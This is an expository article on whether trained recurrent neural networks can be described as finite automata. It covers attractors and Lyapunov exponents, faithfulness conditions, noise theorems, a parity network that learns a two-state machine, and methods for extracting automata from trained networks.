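# When recurrent neural networks resist symbolic description: attractors, drift and chaos

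## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems and as state machines

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. The hidden state holds everything the network keeps of what it has read. Researchers have trained such networks on text, speech and small artificial languages since about 1990, and for almost as long they have tried to work out what the trained networks compute.

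Researchers can describe a recurrent network as a dynamical system or as a state machine. Dynamical systems theory treats the hidden state as a point that moves through a space, toward some places and away from others. Automata theory treats the network as a machine with separate states and a table of rules for moving between them. The table is much easier to read and check, but it can match the network on every string anyone has tried and still fail to match it on the next one.

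### The hidden state as a moving point

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, set out the standard recurrence, which in slightly different letters is

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the hidden state after that step, and F is the update map. In the simplest design, the Elman network, F multiplies the previous state and the input by weight matrices, adds a constant and squashes the result to between −1 and 1. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) have a more complicated F but the same recurrence. A recognizer, which answers yes or no to a string of symbols, also needs an output function f from hidden states to answers.

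When the input symbol is fixed, F depends only on the hidden state. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) therefore treats a network as a collection of dynamical systems, one for each symbol. Reading the string "aab" means applying the map for "a" twice and then the map for "b".

A fixed point of such a map is a hidden state that the map leaves unchanged. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) defines an attractor as a set that no trajectory leaves once inside and that attracts every trajectory starting close enough. An attractor can be a single fixed point, a cycle of points that the state visits in turn, or a much more intricate set. The states that end up in an attractor form its basin.

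Much of what follows depends on what happens to small differences. In the one-dimensional map h → λh + b, two values of h that start a distance d apart are λd apart after one step and λⁿd apart after n steps, because b shifts both equally.

| λ | Fixed points | A gap of 0.001 after 10 steps | An error of ε at every step, after n steps | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (contracting) | one, at 2b, attracting | about 0.000001 | stays below 2ε | −0.69 |
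| 1 (neutral) | every point if b = 0, otherwise none | 0.001 | up to nε | 0 |
| 2 (expanding) | one, at −b, repelling | about 1 | up to (2ⁿ − 1)ε | +0.69 |

The contracting map removes errors, along with any trace of the initial state. The neutral map can store a graded quantity (with b = 0) or count steps (with b = 1), but it doesn't correct errors, so small ones add up, which is called drift. The expanding map turns a difference too small to measure into a large one within a few dozen steps.

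In a network with many units, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of the update map's derivatives at a given state, play the role of λ along the main directions. Small differences between states shrink along directions where the eigenvalue's size is below 1 and grow where it is above 1. A fixed point with some of each is a saddle. Away from fixed points, the Jacobian changes from step to step, so the rate of separation has to be averaged. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate, per step and on a logarithmic scale, at which two nearby trajectories separate. For the one-dimensional map, it is ln|λ|. Chaos requires a positive exponent and a trajectory that stays bounded and never repeats. The map with λ = 2 has a positive exponent but is not chaotic, because its trajectory grows without bound. The average also assumes a long run. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language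 Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a process with few steps, such as the pass through the 6 to 100 or so layers of a transformer, needs finite-time versions of both attractors and exponents.

Sussillo and Barak find fixed points in a trained network by searching for hidden states that minimize ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², which is zero exactly at a fixed point. They then compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes this procedure and adds that networks trained on the same task end up with very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. This is a good reason to describe the dynamics rather than the weights.

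### Automata and information-processing states

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, a rule δ that maps each state and input symbol to the next state, and an output ρ for each state. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the example of a wheel that turns 120 degrees every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. With three states and two lever settings, δ is a table of six entries. Given the starting state and the lever settings, δ and ρ are enough to predict whether the lamp is lit at any later step.

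Turing acknowledged that no machine is strictly discrete. Real wheels move continuously, and the discrete description is a convenient fiction. It works because each click contracts, in the terms of the table above, so small errors do not grow. Roughly accurate knowledge of the state now therefore gives roughly accurate knowledge of it any number of clicks later.

*Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) notes that a recurrent network has the same structure as a finite automaton, with F in the place of δ and f in the place of ρ. However, the automaton has a finite number of states, while the network has a continuum of them. Turning a network into an automaton therefore means deciding which hidden states count as the same. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen gives the definition used in automata theory, which is that two information-processing states are the same if and only if they give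 the same outputs for all possible future inputs. This definition doesn't depend on distance, so two hidden states that are far apart can be the same information-processing state, and two that agree to six decimal places can be different ones.

A toy network with a single unit, for example, starts at h = 0. The symbol a applies h → 0.5h + 0.5, the symbol b applies h → 0.5h − 0.5, and the network outputs yes when h is above 0. Every string leads to its own hidden state, so after 20 symbols there are about a million possible states. But h is always positive after an a and negative after a b, so the output depends only on the last symbol. A two-state automaton therefore matches the network's output on every string.

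### When a grouping is faithful

Let Π be a grouping that assigns each hidden state to a class. It gives a faithful discrete description when there are a rule G and an output ρ on the classes such that

Π(F(h, x)) = G(Π(h), x)  and  f(h) = ρ(Π(h))

for every symbol x and every hidden state h that the network can reach. Updating and then grouping must give the same class as grouping and then updating, and the class must fix the output. Since the first equation holds for one symbol from any reachable state, it holds for two symbols in a row, and so for strings of every length.

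Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, uses the input-free form of the first equation, Π∘F = G∘Π, to define when a physical system computes. The equation is equivalent to a condition that is easier to test: no class may contain two states that the same input sends to different classes. Dehghani shows that the rule G exists and is unique when this condition holds. If it fails, a class has two possible successors for the same input, and the table no longer determines which comes next. According to *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025), partitioning a state space generally has this result, even when the underlying system is deterministic.

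Both equations hold for any network if each hidden state is put in its own class, so every network has a faithful description of some size. The important question is how many classes it needs. The coarsest grouping that satisfies the equations puts two states in the same class when they give the same answers after every continuation. These classes are the information-processing states, and Tiňo and colleagues build their reduced machine by grouping states this way. If h and h′ are in the same class, the states they reach on reading x are also in the same class, because following those states with w is the same as following h and h′ with xw.

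To allow for noise, Dehghani also requires the classes to occupy regions more than twice the noise level apart, and the dynamics to carry each region into the region of its successor. The toy network fails this test. After twenty b's and an a, its state is about 0.0000005, barely above the threshold. Changing the factor from 0.5 to 0.4 puts the states after an a between 1/6 and 5/6, and the states after a b between −5/6 and −1/6. The automaton is the same as before, but the gap of 1/3 between the two classes now protects it against small amounts of noise.

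### Weaker grades of faithfulness

Few trained networks meet the full condition, so it helps to have names for falling short of it.

A network can be faithful to a state machine only up to some length L. In 32-bit arithmetic, the original toy network, with its factor of 0.5, is right on every string of up to 25 symbols. After 25 b's, however, the state is so close to −1 that the computer rounds it to exactly −1. An a then brings the state to exactly 0, and the network wrongly answers no. The same can happen in trained networks. Tiňo and colleagues trained a network with two state units to mimic a four-state machine in which reading more a's should leave each state unchanged. The map for a had only two attracting fixed points, and the network represented the other two states by slow passages near a saddle. It was correct on one b followed by up to 8 a's, and on two b's followed by up to 10.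 With more a's, the hidden state moved into the wrong basin. A careful observer using only short strings would still have recovered the correct four-state diagram.

*Faithful on typical inputs.* The toy network's rounding error appears only when a run of at least 25 b's is followed by an a. In a random string with equal chances of a and b, that happens at about one position in 67 million, so the network would easily pass a test on random strings. It would fail on inputs from a source that often produces such long runs, so this grade is meaningful only when the input source is specified.

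An automaton can match a network's outputs without describing its mechanism. Suppose a network adds 1 to its hidden state at every symbol and answers yes when the total is even. A two-state automaton gives all the same answers, and grouping the totals into even and odd satisfies both equations. But the network keeps a running total on a neutral map, which doesn't shrink errors, so they accumulate. With an error of 0.01 at each step, the total is off by half a unit after 50 steps and the answers become meaningless. The two-state table gives no reason to expect this failure.

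How much a network's mechanism can differ from the automaton its outputs match depends on noise. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the states of the smallest machine that can perform it. As Tiňo and colleagues explain, Casey's analysis assumes a noisy network, where a loop in the automaton requires an attractor in the network. A network that remains correct under noise on inputs of every length therefore contains the automaton, but tests can only check inputs up to some finite length.

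### Three different negative claims

The claim that a network has no symbolic description can mean any of three things, some much stronger than others.

In the mildest case, no finite automaton fits the network. The usual example is the language aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by equally many b's. After n a's, the network must be in a state from which it accepts exactly n b's, so it needs infinitely many classes of states, one for each n. But a counter machine handles the language easily. Weiss and colleagues give one with three states and a single counter, which goes up on a and down on b. They also trained an LSTM on this language with n up to 100 and found that one of its cells clearly acted as a counter. The LSTM stayed correct up to n = 256, after which small imprecisions in the counting accumulated and it began accepting strings with one b too many. In this case, then, the network has a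 short symbolic description, as a counter machine, that is accurate well beyond the training lengths.

A far stronger claim is that no symbolic machine of any kind fits. Read literally, this is false of any network that runs on a computer, as the toy network illustrates. Suppose it answers yes when h is above some threshold θ instead of above 0. The answer then depends on how the string, read backwards, compares with the binary digits of (1 + θ)/2. For θ = 1/3, the digits repeat every two places and three states suffice. For θ = √2 − 1, they never repeat, so no finite automaton is exact, but a short program that computes the digits of √2 still is. Every symbolic machine would fail only if no program could produce the digits of θ, because a program that reproduced the network's answers would reveal those digits. No computer can store such a number. Kolen comes close to the strong claim in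 concluding that information-processing abstractions make no sense for systems with continuous states. That conclusion is too general, since the toy network with the factor 0.4 has a continuous state and two sound classes. The objection is stronger for chaotic networks, which is where Kolen makes it.

People usually need to know whether any compact machine fits the network. With θ = 1/101 the toy network is exactly a finite automaton, but the smallest one has 101 states, even though the network's complete definition takes two lines. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study this property under the name succinctness, meaning the size of the smallest machine of a given kind that recognizes a language. They prove that some languages have small transformers while the smallest equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger. Whether a description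 is too big to write down therefore always depends on the notation, and a network that has no compact automaton may have a compact counter machine.

### Why finite precision does not settle the matter

One could easily argue that all of this is moot, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If the hidden state has D numbers of k bits each, it can take at most 2ᵏᴰ values, so the network is a finite automaton with that many states, as Bergsträßer and colleagues observe. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) also proves the converse for GRUs and one common type of simple network, so at finite precision they are exactly as powerful as finite automata.

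The argument is correct, but we learn almost nothing from it. A GRU with 10 units in 32-bit arithmetic has up to 2³²⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁶. (Turing calculated about 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ for the Manchester computer of 1950.) Nobody can write that table down, and the only way to fill in an entry is to run the network. The table puts every hidden state in its own class. This grouping satisfies the faithfulness condition for contracting, drifting and chaotic networks alike, so we can't use it to distinguish them. The table also depends on the rounding, so running the same weights in 16-bit arithmetic gives a different automaton, although the network may do its task just as before.

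Strictly, an LSTM that counts is finite-state, because a 32-bit floating-point number that goes up by 1 at each step stops growing at 16,777,216, when the format can't represent the next whole number. Weiss and colleagues have to treat the counter's range as unlimited to place the LSTM above the GRU. Their description is still better, because it predicts what the network does with 200 a's followed by 200 b's and explains why the network fails with 300 of each. The finite-state limit would show up only after about 17 million a's.

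Even when a network has finitely many states, a proposed description is hard to verify. For idealized networks with unlimited precision, *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports that no algorithm can decide in general whether two recurrent language models are equivalent. Finite precision makes the question decidable in principle, but an exhaustive check would have to cover a state set of the size just given. In practice, researchers compare outputs on as many strings as their compute allows, or they study the dynamics for a reason to expect agreement beyond the strings tested.

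## A parity network that becomes a two-state automaton

In the streaming parity task, a network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd, and 0 otherwise. A two-state automaton can do this because each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The task is harder for a network than it looks, since flipping any symbol, however early, flips the answer, and some linear recurrent models can't do it.

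In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a simple network with 100 hidden units on all 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols to see how it would come to solve the task. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Training used ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, with small random initial weights and no regularization. Although nothing in training penalized mistakes on longer strings, the error also went to zero in tests on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

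### From a tree to a finite machine

After each pass through the training data, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network. They ran every training string and recorded the final hidden state. Each hidden state became a state of the automaton, but they merged any two that were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. They took the automaton's transitions from the network's update map and its answers from the output function.

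At first the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs, because small weights send all strings to nearly the same point. It then grew into a complete binary tree, with a separate state for every string. Such a tree is a lookup table that fits the training data but has no transitions for an eleventh symbol. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. This made the automaton finite, and the error on longer strings dropped suddenly, for all lengths at once. This timing is good evidence that merging produced the generalization, because a gradual improvement in tracking parity should have reduced the error on moderately long strings first.

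An extracted automaton that fits the training data is right on all strings if each of its states can be reached by a string of at most nine symbols. The training data then cover every transition, so each transition changes the answer exactly when it should. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that it is enough for the training strings to be at least as long as the number of states in the task's own automaton (two, for parity). This isn't quite enough, because a machine that counts ones up to ten and then stops counting has 11 states and fits every training string, but gives the wrong answer on eleven ones.

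The finished automaton still had far more than two states. Van Rossem and Saxe applied Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure that merges states with the same future answers, and got exactly the two-state parity machine. Each of that machine's states therefore occupies several separate spots in the hidden space, so counting clusters would give too many states.

### Why gradient descent merges hidden states

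In a 100-dimensional space, different strings would rarely land on the same point by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states give nearby outputs. Suppose two strings have the same parity, and the network answers correctly after the first but not the second. Moving the second hidden state toward the first improves the second answer. Gradient descent therefore pulls the hidden states together, even though it only reduces error in the answers.

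Their model of this effect takes two strings whose hidden states are a small distance d apart, along with the N continuations that follow them in the training data. It treats the two hidden states as vectors that training can move freely, and the output after each continuation as a smooth function that training can also change freely. Let s be the typical slope of these functions along the line between the two states, so that the two predictions differ by about sd. If the two strings should get the same answers after every continuation, training has to bring sd to zero. It can shrink d, which merges the states, or it can shrink s, which makes the outputs insensitive to the difference. In the model both shrink, while the quantity

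A = d² − (Nτ_y/τ_h) s²

keeps its initial value. Here 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are the effective learning rates of the hidden states and the outputs. If A is negative, s can't reach zero, so d must, and the states merge. If A is positive, d can't reach zero, and the states stay √A apart. For example, let Nτ_y/τ_h be 1. A pair that starts with d = 0.1 and s = 1 ends with d = 0 and s ≈ 0.995. A pair that starts with d = 1 and s = 0.1 ends with d ≈ 0.995 and s = 0.

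Both pairs give the right answers on the training data, but only the merged pair generalizes. Once two hidden states coincide, they give the same answers after every continuation, including those not seen in training. Training makes states that stay apart agree only on the continuations in the training data.

Strings that need different answers after some continuation behave differently. Their final distance satisfies

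d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B)

where B is Nτ_y/τ_h times the mean squared difference between their target outputs. Since B is positive, d never reaches zero, and the model predicts that such pairs don't merge.

In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of strings merged, and the strings in each pair agreed on all possible future outputs. Which pairs merge, and under what conditions, is better evidence for the theory than the number of pairs or their agreement. A single cluster of about 455 strings contains that many pairs, and a network with zero training error could hardly have merged an odd string with an even one, since the two need different outputs.

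With small initial weights, each application of the update map shrinks the distances between hidden states by some average factor G below 1. Long strings therefore start training closer together than short ones. For strings that agree on all outputs, the condition that A is negative becomes roughly

C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. With G = 0.5 and the same N, the right-hand side is 64 times larger for m = 8 than for m = 2. Long strings should therefore merge more readily than short ones, which would explain many of the redundant states. Merging should also require enough training data and small enough initial weights.

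Because C is unknown, we can use the condition to predict the direction of these effects but not where merging begins. The effects went in the predicted directions. Mergers appeared only once the shorter string reached a certain length, although some agreeing pairs above that length stayed apart, perhaps because they never came close during training. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights. All the networks fit their training data, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped abruptly from chance to perfect as these settings changed. A network that has memorized a tree can therefore have the same training error as one that has found the parity machine.

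The simple model doesn't explain why the tree comes first, because the distance between two agreeing states only shrinks in that model. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore also studied a version in which the two hidden states can move at different speeds, and there agreeing pairs first drift apart and then merge. They expect the speed to grow with the length of the string, because the network applies the same weights more times to a longer string. In the trained network, pairs from strings of very different lengths did diverge before merging more often. They also checked whether states merged because all the hidden states were crowding together until they fell under the merging threshold. The mean distance between states rose throughout training, so crowding can't fully explain the merging.

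Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results with tanh units, and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. The mechanism is therefore not specific to parity, though each of these tasks could be solved by a small automaton. A one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear merging in its hidden states.

### Regions that map into themselves

The extraction treats hidden states that are close as the same, which is the step Kolen objects to in extracting automata. In the merger model, too, d approaches zero exponentially but doesn't reach it in finite training time. Whether the two-state description holds at every length therefore depends on what the update maps do to the small differences that remain.

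The test on 10,000 symbols is fairly strong evidence that these differences don't build up, since a bias of 0.0001 per step along a neutral direction would have added up to 1 by the end. But if the long test strings were random, as the validation strings were, the test would miss a failure that appears only after a hundred zeros in a row. A random string of 10,000 symbols usually has no run of a single symbol much longer than 14.

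A guarantee for inputs of every length has to cover whole regions of hidden states. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, define faithfulness by giving each state of the automaton its own separate region. The map for each symbol must carry the whole region into the next state's region, with the right output throughout.

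One of their constructions is a parity network with two units and a single weight parameter, H. One unit should be high when the count of ones is even, and the other when it is odd. Let u be the first unit's value minus the second's. The equations then reduce to an update of u, where a 0 takes u to tanh(Hu/2) and a 1 takes it to −tanh(Hu/2). The sign of u represents the parity.

With H = 4, the map for 0 has attracting fixed points near u = 0.96 and u = −0.96, and near them each step shrinks errors about sixfold. A run of 1s makes the state alternate between the two. Tiňo and colleagues saw the same arrangement in small trained networks, where a symbol that left the automaton's state unchanged produced an attracting fixed point and a symbol that switched between two states produced an attracting cycle of two points. In the parity network, the regions u ≥ 0.44 and u ≤ −0.44 can serve as the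 two states. Even an error of 0.26 in u at every step never moves the state out of the correct region.

With H = 1, the sign of u is still right after every string in exact arithmetic. (Carrasco and colleagues note that with two states any positive H works, if the regions may touch.) However, the map for 0 now has only one fixed point, at u = 0, and each symbol roughly halves u. In 32-bit arithmetic the two units become equal after about 25 symbols, and the parity is lost. Both networks have a faithful two-state description in exact arithmetic, but only the one with H = 4 has dynamics that preserve it despite rounding. The network with H = 1 contracts everywhere and still loses the parity, so the maps have to contract within each region while keeping the regions apart.

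Omlin and Giles had published a similar method in 1996. By Carrasco and colleagues' account, they divided each unit's range into low, forbidden and high values, and studied the fixed points of the sigmoid function to find weights that keep the encoding stable even in the worst case. Such methods work for any finite automaton, and the weights need not be large. For the transitions in the construction above, H must exceed 2 for a two-state machine, about 4.9 for ten states and about 6.2 for thirty.

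People built these networks by hand, and training doesn't reliably find the same solution. Carrasco and colleagues report that in many earlier trained networks, the clusters of hidden states blurred on strings longer than the training strings and eventually merged. Adding noise during training seems to help. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function and found that the units saturated to compensate. The hidden states then formed clusters with deterministic, stable transitions between them.

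### What noise rules out

Regions like these are sufficient for a network to behave as an automaton. By Casey's 1996 theorem, they are also necessary if the network has to stay correct under bounded noise. As Carrasco and colleagues summarize it, the hidden states that correspond to different automaton states must form disjoint closed sets, each with a nonempty interior. An isolated point is not enough, because the slightest noise would move the network off it.

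Casey also drew a broader corollary, that a noisy network of this kind can perform only finite-state computations, but the proof contained a mistake. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that it assumed a bounded, closed set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interiors. This is false, since the interval from 0 to 1 contains the disjoint intervals 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6, and so on forever. They also objected that the underlying theorem had assumed a finite-state language from the start. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, accepted that the proof was wrong, restated the theorem in a more general form and derived the corollary from that.

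To see why the corollary is true, suppose a single unit ranges from −1 to 1 and noise can move it up to 0.1 from its correct value. If the network never makes a mistake, all the values that noise can produce from one state must be equivalent. Every class then contains an interval at least 0.1 long, and at most 20 such intervals fit between −1 and 1 without overlapping. A counter for aⁿbⁿ needs infinitely many classes, so it can't avoid mistakes with this noise.

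Maass and Orponen proved a much more general result, which allows the network to make mistakes. Their theorem assumes that

- the hidden state stays in a bounded region;
- random noise disturbs the state at every step, with a probability density that is continuous in a suitable sense (it may have jumps between a finite number of pieces);
- for some fixed margin ρ above zero, the network gives the right answer with probability at least ½ + ρ on every string, however long.

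Under these assumptions, the language that the network recognizes is regular, so some finite automaton recognizes it too. This holds for any real weights, however small the noise is. Conversely, for every regular language, some network recognizes it without error as long as the noise stays below a bound that depends on the language.

Gaussian noise is more destructive because it has no upper limit. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that under such noise a network can recognize only languages in which, apart from finitely many strings, the last few symbols decide the answer. It can't recognize even the set of strings that begin with 0, or parity, which depends on every symbol. Their proof uses the fact that at each step the noise has at least some probability c of erasing all trace of the past. This may hardly matter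 in practice if c is small. If c is one in a billion, the trace of an early symbol can take around 700 million steps to halve.

| Noise in the hidden state | What some network can recognize at every length |
|---|---|
| None, with rational weights and unlimited precision | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Bounded, and small enough for the language in question | Any regular language, and nothing else |
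| Gaussian | Only languages that the last few symbols decide, apart from finitely many strings |

The top row is a classical result that *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) reviews. It shows how much the noise theorems depend on noise. A trained network normally runs without any, apart from rounding, and rounding is deterministic, so it doesn't have the probability density that Maass and Orponen require. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that van Rossem and Saxe's network is a finite automaton. (ReLU units also have no upper limit, so the assumption of a bounded state would need a separate check.)

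Even for a noisy network, the theorem applies only if the network stays reliable at every length. An LSTM that counts correctly up to 256 and then fails doesn't qualify. The theorem implies that noise must eventually make such a counter fail, but it doesn't provide an automaton that describes what the counter does before then. Even when the theorem applies, the automaton may be far too big to be useful. With 100 units that each range from −1 to 1, and noise of up to 0.01 in each, the counting argument above allows up to about 10²³⁰ classes. Parity needs two, and merging during training reduced the network to few enough states to draw.

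Settling the matter for a particular trained network requires finding the regions and checking where the update maps send them. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, did this for networks that add two binary numbers digit by digit, which requires remembering one carry bit. Anselmi trained tanh networks with only two hidden units on as few as 16 sums, using a loss function that pushes the network toward clear-cut decisions. For simplified versions of the trained weights, Anselmi proved that the hidden state stays in separate regions, that the update maps send each region into the interior of the right one, and that the network therefore adds numbers of any length without error. The proof also covers all sufficiently small changes to the weights, so the result doesn't depend on infinite precision.

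## Extracting automata from trained networks in practice

Anselmi could prove where the hidden states go because the network had only two units. For larger networks, researchers usually run the network on a large sample of strings and build an automaton from either the recorded hidden states or the network's outputs alone.

### Clustering hidden states and splitting clusters

The older method works on the hidden states, in these steps:

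1. Run the network on a sample of strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the recorded states into clusters, each of which becomes a state of the automaton.
3. For each cluster and input symbol, count which clusters the network moves to next.
4. If a cluster has several successors on the same symbol, split it and count again.
5. Merge clusters that give the same outputs after every continuation.

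Suppose, for example, that a network reads strings of a's and answers yes when the length is a multiple of three. Its hidden state is a single number, close to 0.1 at the start, 0.8 after one a, 0.9 after two, and 0.1 again after three. A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters would put 0.1 in one (P) and both 0.8 and 0.9 in the other (Q). The string aaaaa then gives this record:

| a's read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
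|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Answer | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Cluster | P | Q | Q | P | Q | Q |

The answers agree within each cluster, so they don't reveal the problem. But when the network read an a in Q, it stayed in Q twice and moved to P once, so Q breaks the condition for a faithful description. Keeping only the more common successor would give an automaton that stays in Q after the first a and wrongly rejects aaa. Splitting Q by successor separates 0.8 from 0.9, and the three states then form the correct cycle. For multiples of four, Q would start with three groups of hidden states. The first split would separate only the last group, and the other two would then have different successors and need a second split.

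The extracted automaton depends on how finely the researcher divides the network's state space. Omlin and Giles proposed in 1996 to cut each unit's range into equal intervals. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this with two intervals per unit, which already gives 2⁵⁰ cells for a network with 50 units. After 1,000 seconds the automata were still incomplete, often had more than 60,000 states, and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They were often over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but Weiss and colleagues point out that this may only mean that each hidden state had its own cell.

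Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, start instead with a single cluster. Their algorithm alternates between splitting and merging until no conflicts remain in the sample. They applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word in a small artificial version of English. Early machines with five and seven states showed that the network handled unfamiliar sentences by predicting "that" after nearly every noun, which is always grammatical. The algorithm needed 38 rounds to remove every conflict. By then the machines were more accurate but very hard to read, so Jacobsson and colleagues learned about the network from earlier machines that still had conflicts.

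### Querying the network

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, needs no access to the network's hidden states. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

L* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, and treats two prefixes as the same state when their rows match. This applies the definition of an information-processing state to a few continuations instead of all of them. For the network above, the table starts with only the empty suffix. The network rejects both a and aa, so their rows match, and L* proposes the same wrong automaton as before, which rejects every string containing an a. The counterexample aaa leads L* to add the suffix a to the table. The rows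 for a and aa now differ, because the network rejects aa but accepts aaa, and L* proposes the correct three-state cycle.

If a finite automaton exists and every query gets a correct answer, L* finds the smallest one in a number of steps polynomial in its size. The queries make this possible, since finding the smallest automaton from only a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are much harder. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* proves that they are undecidable in general for idealized networks, even when a network is compared with a probabilistic finite automaton rather than another network.

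Weiss and colleagues therefore answered equivalence queries approximately. They compared L*'s automaton with a second one, built by partitioning the hidden states. When the two disagreed on a string, they checked the network's answer to see which was wrong. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample for L*; otherwise, they split a cell of the partition. Every counterexample is therefore a string that L*'s automaton and the network classify differently. However, as they acknowledge, the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network.

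One study trained GRUs to imitate random ten-state automata and stopped each extraction after at most 30 seconds. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on an average of at least 99.8% of random strings at lengths of 10, 50, 100 and 1,000. The extraction method also revealed errors in an LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses, which had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The last complete automaton extracted from this network had 134 states and was almost no better than chance on the training set, so probably no small automaton describes the network.

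Later work showed that extraction depends heavily on the search for counterexamples. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues used the hypothesis automaton to choose test strings and found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had produced.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems extend extraction to noisy data, continuous inputs and control.

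In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract transducers, which are finite automata that write output as they read. One task is to turn "run" plus grammatical tags into "runs". They train a simple recurrent network to predict each piece of output, and penalize large weight matrices to encourage the update map to contract. They then cluster the hidden states and keep the most common transition for each symbol. If two conflicting transitions are both frequent, a classifier splits the cluster. A split can create conflicts in the clusters that lead to the one that was split, so the algorithm checks those again.

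On word inflection, the transducers matched hand-built ones for Cebuano (86.5% correct) and Tajik (93.8%), and came within five percentage points for seven other languages. An expert needs about forty hours to build one by hand. The method did much worse on pronunciation, with accuracy ranging from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. The network reads from left to right and has to choose a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before seeing the next letter.

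*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles inputs that are real numbers or vectors. A transition table can't have a column for every such input, so the extracted automaton labels its transitions with intervals. The algorithm arranges recorded runs in a prefix tree and stores the range of hidden states seen at each node. It then merges nodes if the centers of their ranges lie in similar directions and the nodes either all accept or all reject. The paper tests the algorithm on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small languages, and on versions that replace the two symbols with numbers from −10 to 10. In every case, the extracted automaton had one to four states and 100% fidelity.

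These cases are easy, though, because the new languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so the right division of the inputs is known in advance. If the division is too coarse, the automaton may be unable to distinguish two runs that need different answers. Slimi and colleagues can detect this in their sample and try a finer division, but for a network that reads sensor data, finding a good division may take most of the effort.

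In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract controllers for agents that see only part of their surroundings. They first train a recurrent network by trial and error in a simulator, then train a second network to imitate its actions. The second network's memory can take only a few discrete values, called nodes. They run this network on every combination of node and observation to fill in the controller's table.

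We extract a finite controller because it forms a finite Markov chain when combined with a finite model of the environment, so a model checker can compute the controller's performance by solving equations. The original network has continuous memory, and Hudák and colleagues estimate its performance from 512 simulations. The table compares both with SAYNT, a leading solver that works directly from the model. Higher values are better, and the last two rows show probabilities of success.

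| Problem | States in the model | Network (estimated) | Three-node controller (computed) | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

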